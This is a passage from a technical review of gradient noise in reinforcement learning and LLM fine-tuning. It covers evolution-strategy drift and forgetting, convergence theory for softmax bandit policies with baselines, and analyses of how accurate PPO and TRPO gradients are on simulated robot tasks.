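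With α equal to half of σ and 30 offspring, the drift is as long as one exploratory perturbation after 120 steps, and twice as long after 500. A single random move of that length would probably damage performance on the task being trained. In Hoy and colleagues' model, the updates keep correcting the drift in directions that affect the task, so it accumulates only in directions where the reward is flat.

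Those directions may still matter for other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of evolution strategies on each. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. With 300 steps per task, evolution strategies also clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks.

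*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reports significant forgetting and attributes it to updates that are much larger and less sparse than GRPO's. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a model to give shorter answers and found that, at similar rewards, evolution strategies changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did. Differences in tasks and length of training may explain the disagreement. If the drift is random with respect to another ability, the expected damage to that ability from curvature grows in proportion to T/n, so a short run on one task could do little harm while a long series of tasks does much more.

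### Dependence on pretraining

There is more reason to expect low total curvature after pretraining than before it. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model within a low-dimensional set of changes can work as well as changing all its parameters. This suggests that the parameters need to change in only a few directions for a new task, although it is not a measurement of curvature.

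Training a language model from scratch seems to take far larger populations than fine-tuning does. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices so that a processor can evaluate many perturbed copies of the model together. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model that computes entirely in integers, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576.

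The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uniform guessing. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a transformer by backpropagation with SGD, which scored 3.58, but the two models had different architectures, so this does not show that perturbation is the better training method. They found that pretraining needed large populations, and they consider two-point methods such as MeZO unsuitable for it.

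## Bandits: when noise changes the data the learner will see

In reinforcement learning, a bad step can also spoil the data that the learner collects next. The simplest problem in which this happens is the bandit, where the learner repeatedly chooses one of a few actions and observes a reward for that action alone.

### Estimating a gradient from one reward

Let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, and r(a) the average reward of that action. The objective is the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a). The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so the gradient of J is Σ r(a) ∇π(a). The learner cannot compute this sum because it doesn't know the rewards of actions it hasn't taken. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), which gives

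∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

This gradient is an average over the policy's own choices, so a single choice gives an unbiased estimate of it. The estimate is the observed reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. This is called the score-function estimate, and REINFORCE uses it.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the average gradient estimate. The baseline adds −b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) to that average, which equals −b Σ ∇π(a), and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action chosen.

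The theorems below mostly concern softmax policies, in which each action has its own parameter θ(a) and π(a) is proportional to e^θ(a). The chosen action then becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

### A better action that is rarely tried

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with the better action's probability p equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If p is 0.01, choosing the better action gives a gradient estimate of 1 − p, or 0.99, and choosing the worse one gives zero because its reward is zero. So the estimate is zero 99% of the time, and a batch of 100 choices has a 37% chance of never including the better action. The average estimate is 0.0099, which is the exact gradient, p(1 − p).

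The noise scale here is (1 − p)/p, where p is the policy's probability of choosing the right action. It therefore depends on the policy: it is 99 choices at p = 0.01 and about 10,000 at p = 0.0001. At p = 0.01, a supervised learner that was told the right action and followed the gradient of log p would get a gradient of 0.99 from every example.

A baseline of b = 0.99 removes the noise. Both actions then give an estimate of exactly 0.0099, because a reward of 0 is now below the baseline and counts against the action that earned it. But choosing that baseline requires already knowing that the other action pays 1. The more usual baseline, the policy's current expected reward, is 0.01 here and hardly helps.

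### Why a small gradient can mean a bad policy

The expected reward in this example is an S-shaped function of θ. It bends upwards while p is below one half and downwards after that, so it is not concave (the counterpart of convex for an objective to be maximised). Its slope is 0.0099 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so a guarantee that the gradient becomes small gives almost no information about the quality of the policy.

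Softmax policies have another property that helps. The exact gradient's entry for the best action, a*, is π(a*) times the shortfall, r(a*) − J. A vector is at least as long as any of its entries, so

|g| ≥ π(a*) (r(a*) − J)

This is a gradient-domination property, like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. As long as the best action keeps some probability, the gradient can vanish only when the shortfall does. But here the lower bound on the squared gradient scales with the square of the shortfall, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/t after t steps instead of geometrically. The bound also weakens as the policy concentrates on a wrong action, because π(a*) approaches zero.

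*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) quotes the resulting guarantee for exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If c is 0.01, this bound is at least 1 for the first 50,000 steps, so it guarantees nothing during that time. The two-action example takes fewer steps than the bound suggests, but the number still grows as 1/p. With a learning rate of 1, exact gradient ascent takes about 110 steps to get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and about 10,000 steps to get there from p = 0.0001.

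### Never trying the better action again

Natural policy gradient avoids these plateaus because it measures each step by how much the policy's probabilities change. In the two-action example it divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so the exact natural gradient is 1 everywhere, and moving p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about five steps.

With sampled actions, the method adds η(r − b)/π(a) to the chosen action's parameter, where η is the learning rate. This is still an unbiased estimate of the natural gradient. But suppose the actions give rewards of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, with no baseline, a learning rate of 1 and p = 0.5 initially. If the learner chooses the worse action, the positive reward makes that action more likely, and p drops to 0.12. Another such choice lowers p to 0.04, and a third to 0.015. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse action at every step gives a 41% probability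 that the learner never tries the better one. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.2%, but no positive learning rate makes it zero.

The average update still points in the right direction at every step because choosing the better action, though rare, would cause a very large correction. In the unlucky runs, the learner never chooses that action, so the correction never happens.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. They ran the same problem in its equivalent form, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% over three increasing learning rates, with 100 runs at each.

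They also showed that variance cannot explain the failures. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimising value give equally noisy estimates. They tested this with three actions paying 1, 0.7 and 0, with starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. With the baseline 0.5 above the variance-minimising value, all 15 runs of natural policy gradient reached the best action. With the baseline 0.5 below it, some runs settled on the action that pays 0.7, as did some runs with the variance-minimising baseline itself.

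The variance-minimising baseline can lie below 0.7. When it does, choosing the action with reward 0.7 makes the learner more likely to choose it again. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, every update raises the best action's probability, either directly when the learner chooses that action or indirectly by lowering the probability of another action it chose. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best action with probability 1, although its variance is higher. Setting it requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best actions.

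Another of their remedies keeps the policy's updates from controlling which data the learner sees. The learner draws its actions from a separate distribution that gives every action some minimum probability, and reweights the rewards to keep the gradient estimate unbiased. If this minimum shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, natural policy gradient converges in probability to the best action for any bounded baseline. This is good evidence that the problem comes from the way updates affect later samples.

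### How fast a policy may commit

Mei, Dai and colleagues identified the rate above which a learner commits to an action too quickly. While a learner keeps choosing the same inferior action, the probability of choosing any other action may shrink. If it shrinks as 1/t², the probabilities add up to a finite total, and there is a positive probability that the learner never tries another action. If it shrinks as 1/t, the total is infinite, and the learner eventually tries another action. The committal rate is the power of 1/t at which this probability shrinks. To reach the best action with certainty, an algorithm needs a committal rate of at most 1 for every inferior action.

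Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Its update to the chosen action's parameter is proportional to 1 − π(a), so the steps shrink as π(a) approaches 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline takes steps of at least a fixed size, so the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially.

If an algorithm commits to some inferior action as fast as to the best one, it therefore cannot both reach the best action with certainty and converge faster than 1/t. The theorem also requires that choosing the best action at every step makes its probability at least as high as any other sequence of choices would. It assumes positive rewards observed without noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from which actions the learner samples.

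A fast but unreliable algorithm can still be useful if you run it several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 22% chance of failing, five independent runs all fail about 0.05% of the time. Mei, Dai and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between speed and reliability also explains why algorithms such as PPO succeed with some random seeds and fail with others. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover PPO's clipped updates.

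*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proved that natural policy gradient does reach the best action if the baseline is the policy's exact expected reward. When the policy almost always chooses one action, its expected reward is close to that action's reward, so the difference between them is close to zero and choosing the action again barely changes the policy. Reduced variance cannot explain the result, because the update divides by the probability of the chosen action with or without this baseline, and its variance is unbounded in both cases.

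| Update for a softmax policy | With exact gradients | With sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Shortfall falls as 1/t | Reaches the best action |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | Geometric convergence | Can settle on a worse action |
| Policy gradient rescaled to a fixed length | Geometric convergence | Can settle on a worse action |
| Natural policy gradient, expected reward as baseline | Geometric convergence | Reaches the best action, at a rate of 1/t |

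The guarantee for noisy rewards uses a learning rate that depends on the true average rewards, which the learner doesn't have access to. The guarantee can also take a very long time to have an effect. In a simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97, and the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, whose average reward was 0.95. Each sampled reward was 3 above or below its action's average. The policy stayed on the second-best action for about 8 million steps before it moved away from it.

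### Plain policy gradient with a constant learning rate

Standard theory requires the learning rate to shrink unless the noise shrinks. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that plain softmax policy gradient can use a small constant learning rate. The average squared length of its estimates is at most a constant times |g|, and the curvature is at most 3|g|. The curvature penalty on a step is proportional to the product of the two, so it shrinks as |g|², as fast as the expected gain from the slope.

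The gradient's accuracy matters little in the two-action problem with rewards of 2 and 1. With plain policy gradient and no baseline, the noise scale is about 100 when the probability of choosing the better action is p = 0.99, and about 10,000 when p = 0.9999, so the estimates get worse as the policy improves. But the objective also gets flatter, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the expected gain is about 20 times the curvature penalty at both points.

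The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward. It shows that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 and that its expected shortfall falls as 1/t. But the theorem allows a learning rate of only about 0.00007 for four actions whose closest average rewards differ by 0.15. The bound also depends on the lowest probability the policy gives the best action, and in the worst case the policy makes almost no progress for a time proportional to 1/π(a*).

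Simulations with ten actions showed such plateaus when the best action started with a probability of 0.02 or 0.03. Using the average of past rewards as the baseline worsened performance. The learner had mostly chosen one inferior action, so the average was close to that action's reward and only slightly below the best action's. When the learner chose the best action, the update was therefore smaller than it would have been without a baseline.

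*Small steps no more*, by Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate. The factor 1 − π(a) ensures that the learner never stops trying alternatives, however large the rate. The proof then shows that the best action is among those the learner keeps choosing, and that the learner gradually comes to choose it over the others. The proof still assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to bandits in which the actions share parameters through a set of features, under further conditions on those features.

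These results describe the limit, which can take many steps to approach. *Small steps no more* tested each learning rate in ten runs of a million steps, using four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At 100, one run was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three were. Most of the other runs at these high rates converged even faster than those at 1 and 10.

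### The cost of picking a winner too early

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action, so it includes the reward lost during a long plateau. With two actions, a learning rate slightly below the gap between their rewards is small enough to keep regret low, but such a rate can be far too high when there are many actions.

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.95, many others give 0, and by chance, early updates have left the best action with a probability of 0.04 and the second-best with 0.06. The expected reward is 0.097. The exact gradient for each action's parameter is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds this average, or 0.036 for the best action and 0.051 for the second-best. So even an exact step increases the second-best action's lead. By the time the poor actions have lost almost all their probability, the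 second-best action may have nearly all of it.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved that in a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient, the regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two best actions. For a gap of 0.05, Δ² is 0.0025. In this construction the number of actions grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so the result doesn't contradict eventual convergence for a fixed set of actions.

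A companion paper, Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves an upper bound on regret for ordinary discrete steps. If the learning rate η is at most of order Δ²/log n for a run of n steps, the regret with k actions is at most of order k log k log n / η. Lattimore also reports that Dorian Baudry and colleagues found a small error in the 2023 proof that regret grows only logarithmically. The corrected proof probably gives a bound that is a power of the logarithm.

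*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes the condition on the learning rate in the continuous-time model. Its threshold for logarithmic regret is inversely proportional to the number of actions, which matches a conjecture by Baudry and colleagues.

### When noise grows near the optimum

In softmax bandits, falling curvature compensates for increasingly noisy gradients, but this does not always happen in continuous control. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) computed the noise scale exactly for controllers that add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a linear function of the system's state.

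When σ is small, the random part of the action changes the reward by an amount roughly proportional to σ. The score-function estimate multiplies the whole reward by a score whose typical size is proportional to 1/σ. For a task with a single decision, the noise scale therefore grows as σ₀²/σ², where σ₀ is the spread of the starting states, assumed much larger than σ. Halving the exploration noise quadruples the number of samples needed for the same accuracy.

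The best controller in these problems adds no noise, so successful training drives σ towards zero and the noise scale towards infinity. In the single-decision case, the reward is quadratic in the controller's gains, so its curvature with respect to the gains does not shrink. On a simple simulated system with 30 decisions per trial, exact gradient ascent converged smoothly, while SGD and Adam began to oscillate near the optimum.

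In another system, a single noisy step near the optimum sharply reduced σ. This made the next gradient estimates much noisier, and performance collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, but exact gradients prevented it, so sampling error was the cause.

An exact baseline can remove the part of the noise that grows as σ shrinks. Any fixed error in the baseline brings that noise back, which limits how much a learned critic can help. Rewarding randomness in the policy, known as entropy regularisation, gives σ a positive target, but a bad enough update can still push σ far below that target.

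### Problems with many steps

In a long task, useful samples can be rare even when each decision is reasonably likely to be right. If a reward requires ten correct choices in a row and the policy gets each right half the time, only about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

The convergence theorems for many-step tasks need stronger assumptions or give weaker guarantees. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually reaches the optimal policy. But Mei, Dai and colleagues note that the constant in the convergence bound can be exponentially small in the number of states. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends its 1/t rate for sampled natural gradients to many-step tasks, provided training can start in any state and the learner knows the exact long-run value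 of each action it samples.

*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) shows geometric convergence for some problems with continuous states and actions. Entropy regularisation helps keep the gradient-domination property from vanishing during training. The result covers exact gradients followed in continuous time, without sampling noise.

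Chung and colleagues tested whether baselines have the same effect in a task with many steps. Their agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, passing goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, to reach one worth 1 in the furthest room. They used natural policy gradient with exact action values and again shifted the variance-minimising baseline up or down by equal amounts. With higher baselines, policies stayed random for longer and tended to earn more, although they never fully converged to the best route. With the baseline lowered by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

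## PPO and TRPO on simulated robots: near-zero correlation and steady improvement

A robot makes hundreds of choices in a row, and each one affects the situations it meets later, whereas a choice in a bandit problem earns a reward and leaves the next problem unchanged. Much of the research on such robot tasks uses a physics simulator called MuJoCo. A neural network takes the positions and speeds of the simulated robot's joints as input and sets the force at each joint. The reward comes mostly from moving forward without falling. The Hopper robot has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a whole body and is the hardest of the three to control.

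TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization, 2015) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017), both from John Schulman and colleagues, are two of the best-known algorithms for these tasks. They train capable policies even though their gradient estimates are nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

### What TRPO and PPO add to the policy gradient

Both algorithms work in cycles. The current policy controls the robot for about 2,000 steps while the program records each state (the robot's situation) and the action taken in it. The program uses these state-action pairs to update the policy, then discards them and collects new ones.

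The advantage A(s, a) measures how much more future reward the policy can expect after taking action a in state s than it can expect from that state on average. If J is the expected reward and A the advantage under the old policy, then

J(new) − J(old) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

where ρ(s) counts the new policy's visits to state s, with later visits counting less. The recorded data comes from the old policy, so the program doesn't know these counts. It uses the old policy's counts instead, which gives a surrogate objective. To estimate the surrogate, it multiplies each recorded advantage by the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). At the old policy, the surrogate has the same gradient as J. As the policy changes, the robot reaches different states and the surrogate becomes less reliable.

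TRPO therefore limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. Enforcing this limit requires computationally intensive second-order calculations. PPO instead clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action has a positive advantage, making it more likely raises the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. As *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, this removes the incentive to move further but keeps the gradient if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. Updates for other samples can still push the ratio past 1.2, and the clipped sample then has no gradient to lower it.

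Both algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. At each step, the program compares the critic's prediction with the reward received plus the prediction for the next state. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of these differences over the following steps. With the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used, the weights halve about every 11 steps, so the estimate relies on the critic for most of the later reward.

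PPO makes several passes over each batch. With 2,048 state-action pairs, minibatches of 64 and ten passes, it takes 320 gradient steps before collecting new data.

### How close the estimates are to the true gradient

Ilyas and colleagues froze policies at several points in training and drew ten independent gradient estimates at each sample size. They compared the estimates with one another and with a reference gradient estimated from up to ten million state-action pairs. At the usual 2,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity with the reference was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on Humanoid than on Hopper and Walker2d, and it fell as training went on. The steps the optimisers computed from these gradients were similarly inaccurate. Meanwhile, the agents kept improving and were still far from the maximum possible reward.

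A negative average cosine is surprising because the reference is itself an average of such estimates, so their mean inner product with it should be positive. With only ten estimates, the negative average could be chance. Skewed noise could also cause it, as in the earlier example with readings of 4 and −1. If a few long estimates point the right way and many short ones point slightly the wrong way, the average cosine can be negative even though the average estimate is correct. The reference also uses the critic's advantage estimates, so these cosines measure noise but not bias from the critic.

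The 2,000 pairs contain much less information than 2,000 independent samples would. A batch covers many separate attempts when an untrained humanoid falls almost at once, but only about two when a trained one stays up for the full 1,000 steps of an episode, as it can. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) reports that PPO reached the same final performance using only a subset of the pairs in each batch, which also suggests that many are redundant.

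This partly explains why the estimates get worse during training. The true gradient may also shrink while the noise does not, as in language-model training. Exploration often decreases too, and Han and Yang showed that this can make the noise scale grow without limit. More recently, Wei and colleagues also found an effect of task difficulty, with a higher noise scale on HalfCheetah, a running robot, than on the simpler Pendulum task.

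### An inaccurate critic that still matters

The critic's predictions matched its training targets well, including on new data. But Ilyas and colleagues found that these predictions differed by about 50% from the rewards the Walker2d policy went on to receive. The targets include the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic can fit them closely while repeating old errors.

To see how much the critic reduced noise, the researchers recomputed the gradient estimates with no baseline and with a much better baseline, which they fitted to the rewards following five million state-action pairs. The better baseline reduced the noise substantially, but at the usual batch size the ordinary critic reduced it only slightly compared with no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

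A small change in cosine can have a large effect when the cosine is near zero. Going from 0.03 to 0.06 turns the estimate by less than two degrees, from 88.3 to 86.6 degrees away from the true gradient, but it makes each step four times as useful under the squared-cosine rule, or twice as useful if steps have a fixed length. The gain compounds over training because a better policy collects better data. A missing baseline may do further harm by making the policy commit too early to actions it happened to try, as in the bandit examples.

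### When the surrogate rises and the reward falls

Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the expected reward around a policy, along the direction of the next update and along a random direction. When they estimated each point from a few trajectories, the surface looked too jagged to tell good policies from bad ones. With many trajectories, it was fairly smooth. Most of the jaggedness was therefore measurement noise, and many noisy steps could still follow the smooth slope.

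The surrogate rose and fell with the true reward early in training, but later, updates that raised it often lowered the reward. With several orders of magnitude more data, the mismatch shrank considerably for TRPO, but PPO's steps still led towards lower reward, so sampling noise in the surrogate cannot fully explain PPO's mismatch. These plots cover selected moments in training, so they are compatible with a run that improves on average, but they do not explain the improvement.

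### Whether many small steps are enough

The hundred-step argument gives a rough estimate of how much progress many weakly correlated updates can make. A run of a million simulator steps provides 488 batches of 2,048. Suppose each batch moves the policy one unit, the estimates have a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, and the true gradient keeps the same direction. The policy then moves 49 units along the gradient and about 22 units sideways. With a cosine of 0.03, it moves 15 units along the gradient and about 22 sideways, so its total displacement still has a cosine of more than 0.5 with the gradient. A policy can therefore improve steadily even when each update has near-zero correlation with the true gradient.

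Comparing PPO with exact gradients shows roughly how much the noise costs. In *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026), researchers used simulators that provide derivatives, so they could compute the policy gradient by backpropagation through the physics. To reach the same performance, PPO needed more gradient steps on all four tasks:

| Task | PPO's gradient steps, as a multiple of those with exact gradients |
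|---|---|
| Pushing a block (PushT) | 3.9 |
| Moving a point mass | 6.7 |
| Steering a point mass (PointMassNavigate) | 9.2 |
| Reaching with a robot arm (FrankaReach) | 15.9 |

If every step had the same length and its benefit were proportional to its cosine, these ratios would correspond to average cosines between 0.06 and 0.26. This is only a rough guide, because the two methods also differ in other ways and the tasks are simpler than Humanoid. Still, the loss of efficiency is moderate, as we would expect if small improvements accumulate over many steps.

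Hu, Pi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications*, offered another explanation in reply to Ilyas and colleagues. Under the old policy, the advantages average zero in every state, so the identity above can also be written as

J(new) − J(old) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] A(s, a)

If every action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every action with a negative one becomes less likely, no term in the sum is negative and the expected reward cannot fall. This depends only on the signs of the advantages, not their sizes. Overestimating some advantages fivefold gives a gradient with the wrong direction, but the update could still improve the policy. Hu and colleagues show that PPO's clipped objective works much like this. It raises or lowers each sampled action's probability according to the sign of its advantage, then stops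 once the probability has changed by a set margin.

This helps explain why rough advantage estimates can be good enough. However, the guarantee requires the right change for every action in every state, and a batch contains only about 2,000 state-action pairs. The network shares parameters across states, so a correct change in one state can cause a wrong one in another. Noise can also reverse the sign of an estimated advantage as well as change its size.

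### What repeated passes and momentum contribute

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes each PPO cycle as a first step that follows the policy gradient and later steps that follow the surrogate with increasing bias. The paper proves that, under standard smoothness and boundedness assumptions, this bias is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the data was collected.

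For exact gradients, this gives a bound on a whole run. Let each of C cycles have K steps with learning rate η, let G bound the length of the surrogate gradients, and let Δ be the initial shortfall in reward. At the best point of the run, the true gradient g satisfies

|g|² ≤ 2Δ/(ηCK) + ⅙ η² (K − 1)(2K − 1) R²G²

After k steps in a cycle, the parameters have moved at most ηkG, so the bias is at most RηkG. Averaging the square of this bound over the cycle gives the second term. Going from one step per batch to ten divides the first term by ten but raises the second from zero to 28.5 η²R²G². Reuse therefore helps when the learning rate is well below the largest safe value, because the extra steps make progress that would otherwise need new data. If a single step is already as long as it should be, reuse can make things worse.

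The extra passes can move the policy further for the same amount of data, but they add no new information about the true gradient. All ten passes follow the same batch's sampling error, whereas ten new batches would average out their errors. Döring and colleagues point to other benefits, such as more training for the critic and minibatches that mix pairs from different times.

Momentum within PPO has a similar limitation. With Adam's usual setting, the weight of each gradient in the running average halves about every seven steps. By the end of a 320-step cycle, the previous batch's gradients have almost no weight, so the average reduces noise between minibatches but hardly any of the noise between batches.

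In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) tested momentum across batches. They treated the total parameter change from each PPO cycle as one gradient estimate, then rescaled it or combined it with the changes from earlier cycles. They tuned ordinary PPO with 600 trials per task and ran each method 64 times per task for the final comparison. Rescaling improved performance by 5–10% on Brax, a set of simulated robots, and on Jumanji, a set of planning and puzzle tasks. Momentum also helped on both, but neither change helped on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Averaging over batches therefore helps on some tasks, but PPO learns well without it.

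### When better gradients do not mean better learning

If gradient noise were the main obstacle, policies with more accurate gradients should learn faster. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways for a PPO policy to control a robot's joints: setting forces directly, setting target speeds or setting target positions. At 20 points in training, it measures the cosine similarity between PPO's 64-sample gradients and a reference gradient from ten million samples, averaged over ten runs.

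On Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, the versions that learned better had less accurate gradient estimates. The same was true for a walking robot during the first 700,000 steps, after which the order reversed. Learning quickly may also make the estimates less accurate, because the policy soon reaches a flatter part of the landscape, where the true gradient is short and the same amount of noise lowers the cosine similarity more.

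A direct test on Reacher avoids this problem. Schneider and colleagues retrained the policies with 100,000 samples per gradient instead of 64. For the same number of gradient steps, policies that controlled speed or position learned much faster and reached a higher final reward. Policies that controlled forces directly still did badly. Their loss surface was rugged, with many local optima that more accurate gradients do not remove. The larger batches used about 1,600 times as many samples per step, so the improvement does not show that small batches are inefficient.

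*Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) had already reported that removing gradient noise is not always enough to train a good policy. In a small grid world, policies trained with the exact gradient still did poorly because of the shape of the objective. Rewarding randomness in the policy improved their results.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that better gradient estimates could require a lower learning rate, and could even lead to degenerate behaviour. The single-step rule that less noise allows a higher learning rate therefore did not always hold. One possible reason is that Adam's steps stay about the same length when the noise falls but cancel each other out less, so the policy moves further on each batch, into regions where the surrogate objective is wrong.

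### Steep directions in reinforcement learning

The division between steep and flat directions carries over from supervised learning to reinforcement learning better than the rule for learning rates does. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) studies PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses data from a large store of past experience, on twelve control tasks. The researchers estimated the Hessian from up to a million state-action pairs and found the 100 steepest directions for the policy and the critic.

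In both the policy and critic networks, a few directions were much steeper than the rest. The 100 steepest made up about 2% of all directions in PPO's networks and 0.14% in SAC's policy, but contained a far larger share of the gradient's squared length. This share was clearly higher for the critic than for the policy, and often higher for SAC's policy than for PPO's. This fits the idea that the pattern is strongest where training most resembles supervised learning, since a critic learns to predict numbers and SAC's store of old data changes slowly.

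The steep subspace also changed slowly. Over 400,000 simulator steps, its overlap with the original subspace fell but stayed well above zero. In longer SAC runs, the overlap dropped slightly once new data had replaced everything in the replay buffer, so some of the change came from the data rather than the parameters.

Gradients estimated from small samples lay in the steep subspace to a considerable extent, though slightly less than precise gradients did. Small-sample gradients are mostly noise, so much of the noise must also lie in steep directions, as it does in image classifiers.

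The researchers suggest restricting optimisation or exploration to the steep directions. In supervised learning, however, Song and colleagues found that only updates outside the steep subspace kept lowering the loss. The same could be true of control tasks, since the experiments on them measured the gradient's direction but didn't test which part of the gradient improved the policy.

### Cliffs in the reward landscape

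Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, mapped the reward around trained policies in 27 environments, including robots and Atari games. They then followed accurate estimates of the policy gradient from checkpoints throughout training. In almost every environment, the reward along this direction sometimes rose or stayed level briefly, then dropped sharply at what they called cliffs. The reward changed much more gradually along random directions.

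To find out whether cliffs affect training, they selected 12 checkpoints where the reward fell by at least half within a short distance, and 12 others. They continued training from each with PPO and with A2C, a simpler actor-critic method without clipping, for 2,048 simulator steps. The table gives the range of average changes in reward over eight combinations of settings:

| Algorithm | Checkpoints near a cliff | Other checkpoints |
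|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

Over a few updates, PPO's reward hardly changed anywhere, even where A2C usually made gains. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids cliffs, which would support a popular explanation for its success, but the results show only that PPO was more cautious in general. Some of the learning rates were also deliberately high, so the experiment doesn't show how often cliffs harm well-tuned training.

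*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* offers an explanation for the cliffs. If the gradient lies mostly in directions of high curvature, the reward should bend sharply along it and much less along a random direction. However, the paper measures the curvature of the training loss, which can differ considerably from the reward. If the explanation is right, noisy gradients may offer some protection, because a step with a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient moves only a tenth of its length towards the cliff, while an accurate step moves its full length.

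Some reward landscapes may not have a well-defined slope. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) used chaos theory to show how the objective can be rough at every scale, and traced some training failures to this roughness. Where the objective is this rough, no finite curvature bound L exists, so the single-step guarantee does not apply even to exact gradients.

### Sudden failures and how training recovers

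In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how single updates affect performance. They took 600 policies from training runs of PPO, SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, on a simulated four-legged robot. From each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with different data, and measured the reward of every updated policy with no randomness in its actions or in the simulator.

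Policies with similar average rewards could react very differently to updates. Nearly all updates to some policies gave about the same reward, while up to roughly 10% of updates to others cut the reward to less than half its most common value. For TD3 policies on several robots, the failing and successful versions usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly made a misstep. The two-legged walker fell over, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward.

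Despite these failures, when Rahn and colleagues moved in a straight line between the parameters of two good policies from the same TD3 run, they usually found no region of low reward, even when the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. Lines between policies from different runs crossed large regions of low reward. Researchers have found similar low-loss paths between networks in supervised learning, although in reinforcement learning both the data and the critic's objective change during training.

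This may help explain how training recovers from bad updates. A policy that has just started making the robot fall over can still be very close to many policies that make it walk, so a small change may restore its performance.

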